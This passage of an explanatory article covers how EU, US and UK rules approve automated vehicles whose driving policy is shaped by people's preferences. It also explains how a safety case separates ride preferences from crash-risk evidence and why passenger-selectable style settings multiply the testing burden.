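Viewers' preferences can't establish any of this, because that requires comparing a simulated car with a real one. The European Commission does, however, describe driving simulators as a way to test how people and the automated system interact. Such tests could cover whether a passenger understands a warning, which is a different question from whether they like the ride.

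After approval, the rules also require manufacturers to report critical events without delay and show every year that the system's performance in traffic is consistent with what they demonstrated beforehand. EU law has limited most of these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift that cap with automated valet parking, which has a speed limit of 30 km/h and its own list of tests.

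**The United States** does not require federal approval of a driving policy before sale, so there is no federal test that the policy's simulator must pass. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards for equipment such as brakes, and NHTSA can act against defects afterwards. The agency has withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

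NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. It is taking comments until July 2027, so the new guidance won't be ready soon. The UN rules could eventually matter too. The United States is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, but can decline if it gives a reason, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Congress is still considering a federal framework, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. For now, preference evidence has no formal role, and manufacturers can use it however they like when designing a car.

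**Britain's** Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles used to judge this must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations and doesn't prescribe how to show that a simulator is credible. The government consulted the public on the draft principles, which gives public opinion a role it lacks elsewhere in this process. The public's answers can help decide how safe a car should be around cyclists, but testing has to show whether a particular car meets that standard.

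### What the safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones, explains why together they are sufficient, and attaches evidence to each. For a policy chosen by comparisons, it might include these claims, with invented numbers:

1. Eighty people answered the queries, 50 as passengers and 30 as cyclists or pedestrians. None of them worked for the developer.
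2. They watched each drive from the position they were asked to imagine, and every clip ran until the manoeuvre was over. The simulator logged the smallest gap in each clip.
3. Before the first query, engineers fixed the shortest following distance, the speed limits and the highest acceptable crash rate. The search could not select a setting outside the fixed distance and speed limits.
4. After the final choice, the developer froze the policy and tested it on 5,000 fresh scenarios, in a second simulator and on a track. Nobody changed it between tests.

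An assessor should try to disprove each claim. For the third, they could run the most extreme settings the search was allowed to choose. For the fourth, they could compare the software versions in the test logs with the one in the car. They should also ask how many policies failed the fresh scenarios before this one passed, since a developer who keeps testing new policies on the same 5,000 scenarios will eventually find one that passes.

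A useful way to test the argument that the car is safe is to remove the first two claims. If the argument still holds, people's preferences have influenced only the car's driving style. If it doesn't, it relied on viewers' opinions as evidence about crash risk. Safety standards already make a similar separation. For example, BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* covers safety on motorway-type roads but not comfort or energy efficiency.

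The first two claims still support the developer's view that passengers will accept the ride. Acceptance can affect safety in a car with a steering wheel, because an uneasy passenger may grab the wheel.

### When passengers can change the driving style

If the car has a style menu, the developer needs evidence for every setting a passenger can reach, not just for one frozen policy. Three following distances, three levels of braking and three cornering speeds make 27 combinations. Testing each one 100 times against a single hazard takes 2,700 runs. The Californian track tests completed about 25 runs in half a day. At that pace, 2,700 runs would take 54 days, so most of them would have to be done in a simulator. Passengers can also change settings during a trip, which adds 702 possible switches from one combination to another.

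Testing only the presets that seem natural can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the car is again travelling at 25 m/s, reacts after half a second and follows a car that brakes at 8 m/s². A "sporty" preset follows at 30 m and brakes at up to 6 m/s². It is safe because it needs only 25.5 m. A "relaxed" preset follows at 60 m and brakes at up to 4 m/s². It is also safe, because it needs about 52 m. But if a passenger combines the 30 m gap with the 4 m/s² braking limit, the car will still need about 52 m and will hit the car in front. The obvious remedy is to let the car brake as hard as it can in an emergency, whatever the passenger's settings.

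A continuous slider has too many positions to test each one. For some settings, the developer can argue that one end is the worst case. If everything else is equal, a policy that avoids a crash when the car ahead brakes hard at the shortest following gap will also avoid one at longer gaps. Other settings have no obvious worst case. Slow driving leaves more time to react, but on a motorway it encourages other drivers to overtake and cut in.

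The safety argument is weakest for neural networks that take preference weights as input while driving, because a setting between two safe ones may be unsafe. A developer who can't test such a network densely across its whole range of weights should offer a few fixed presets instead.

Approval systems also have to keep track of these settings. The EU rules use an identification number for the software that matters to a vehicle's approval. Choosing a different setting from a menu in that software presumably wouldn't change the number, even if it made the car drive quite differently, so the approval file needs to describe the menu and the limits on it. A car that keeps learning from its passenger's choices is harder to approve, because each update creates an untested policy. The developer could let the car learn only which of the tested presets the passenger likes, and when.
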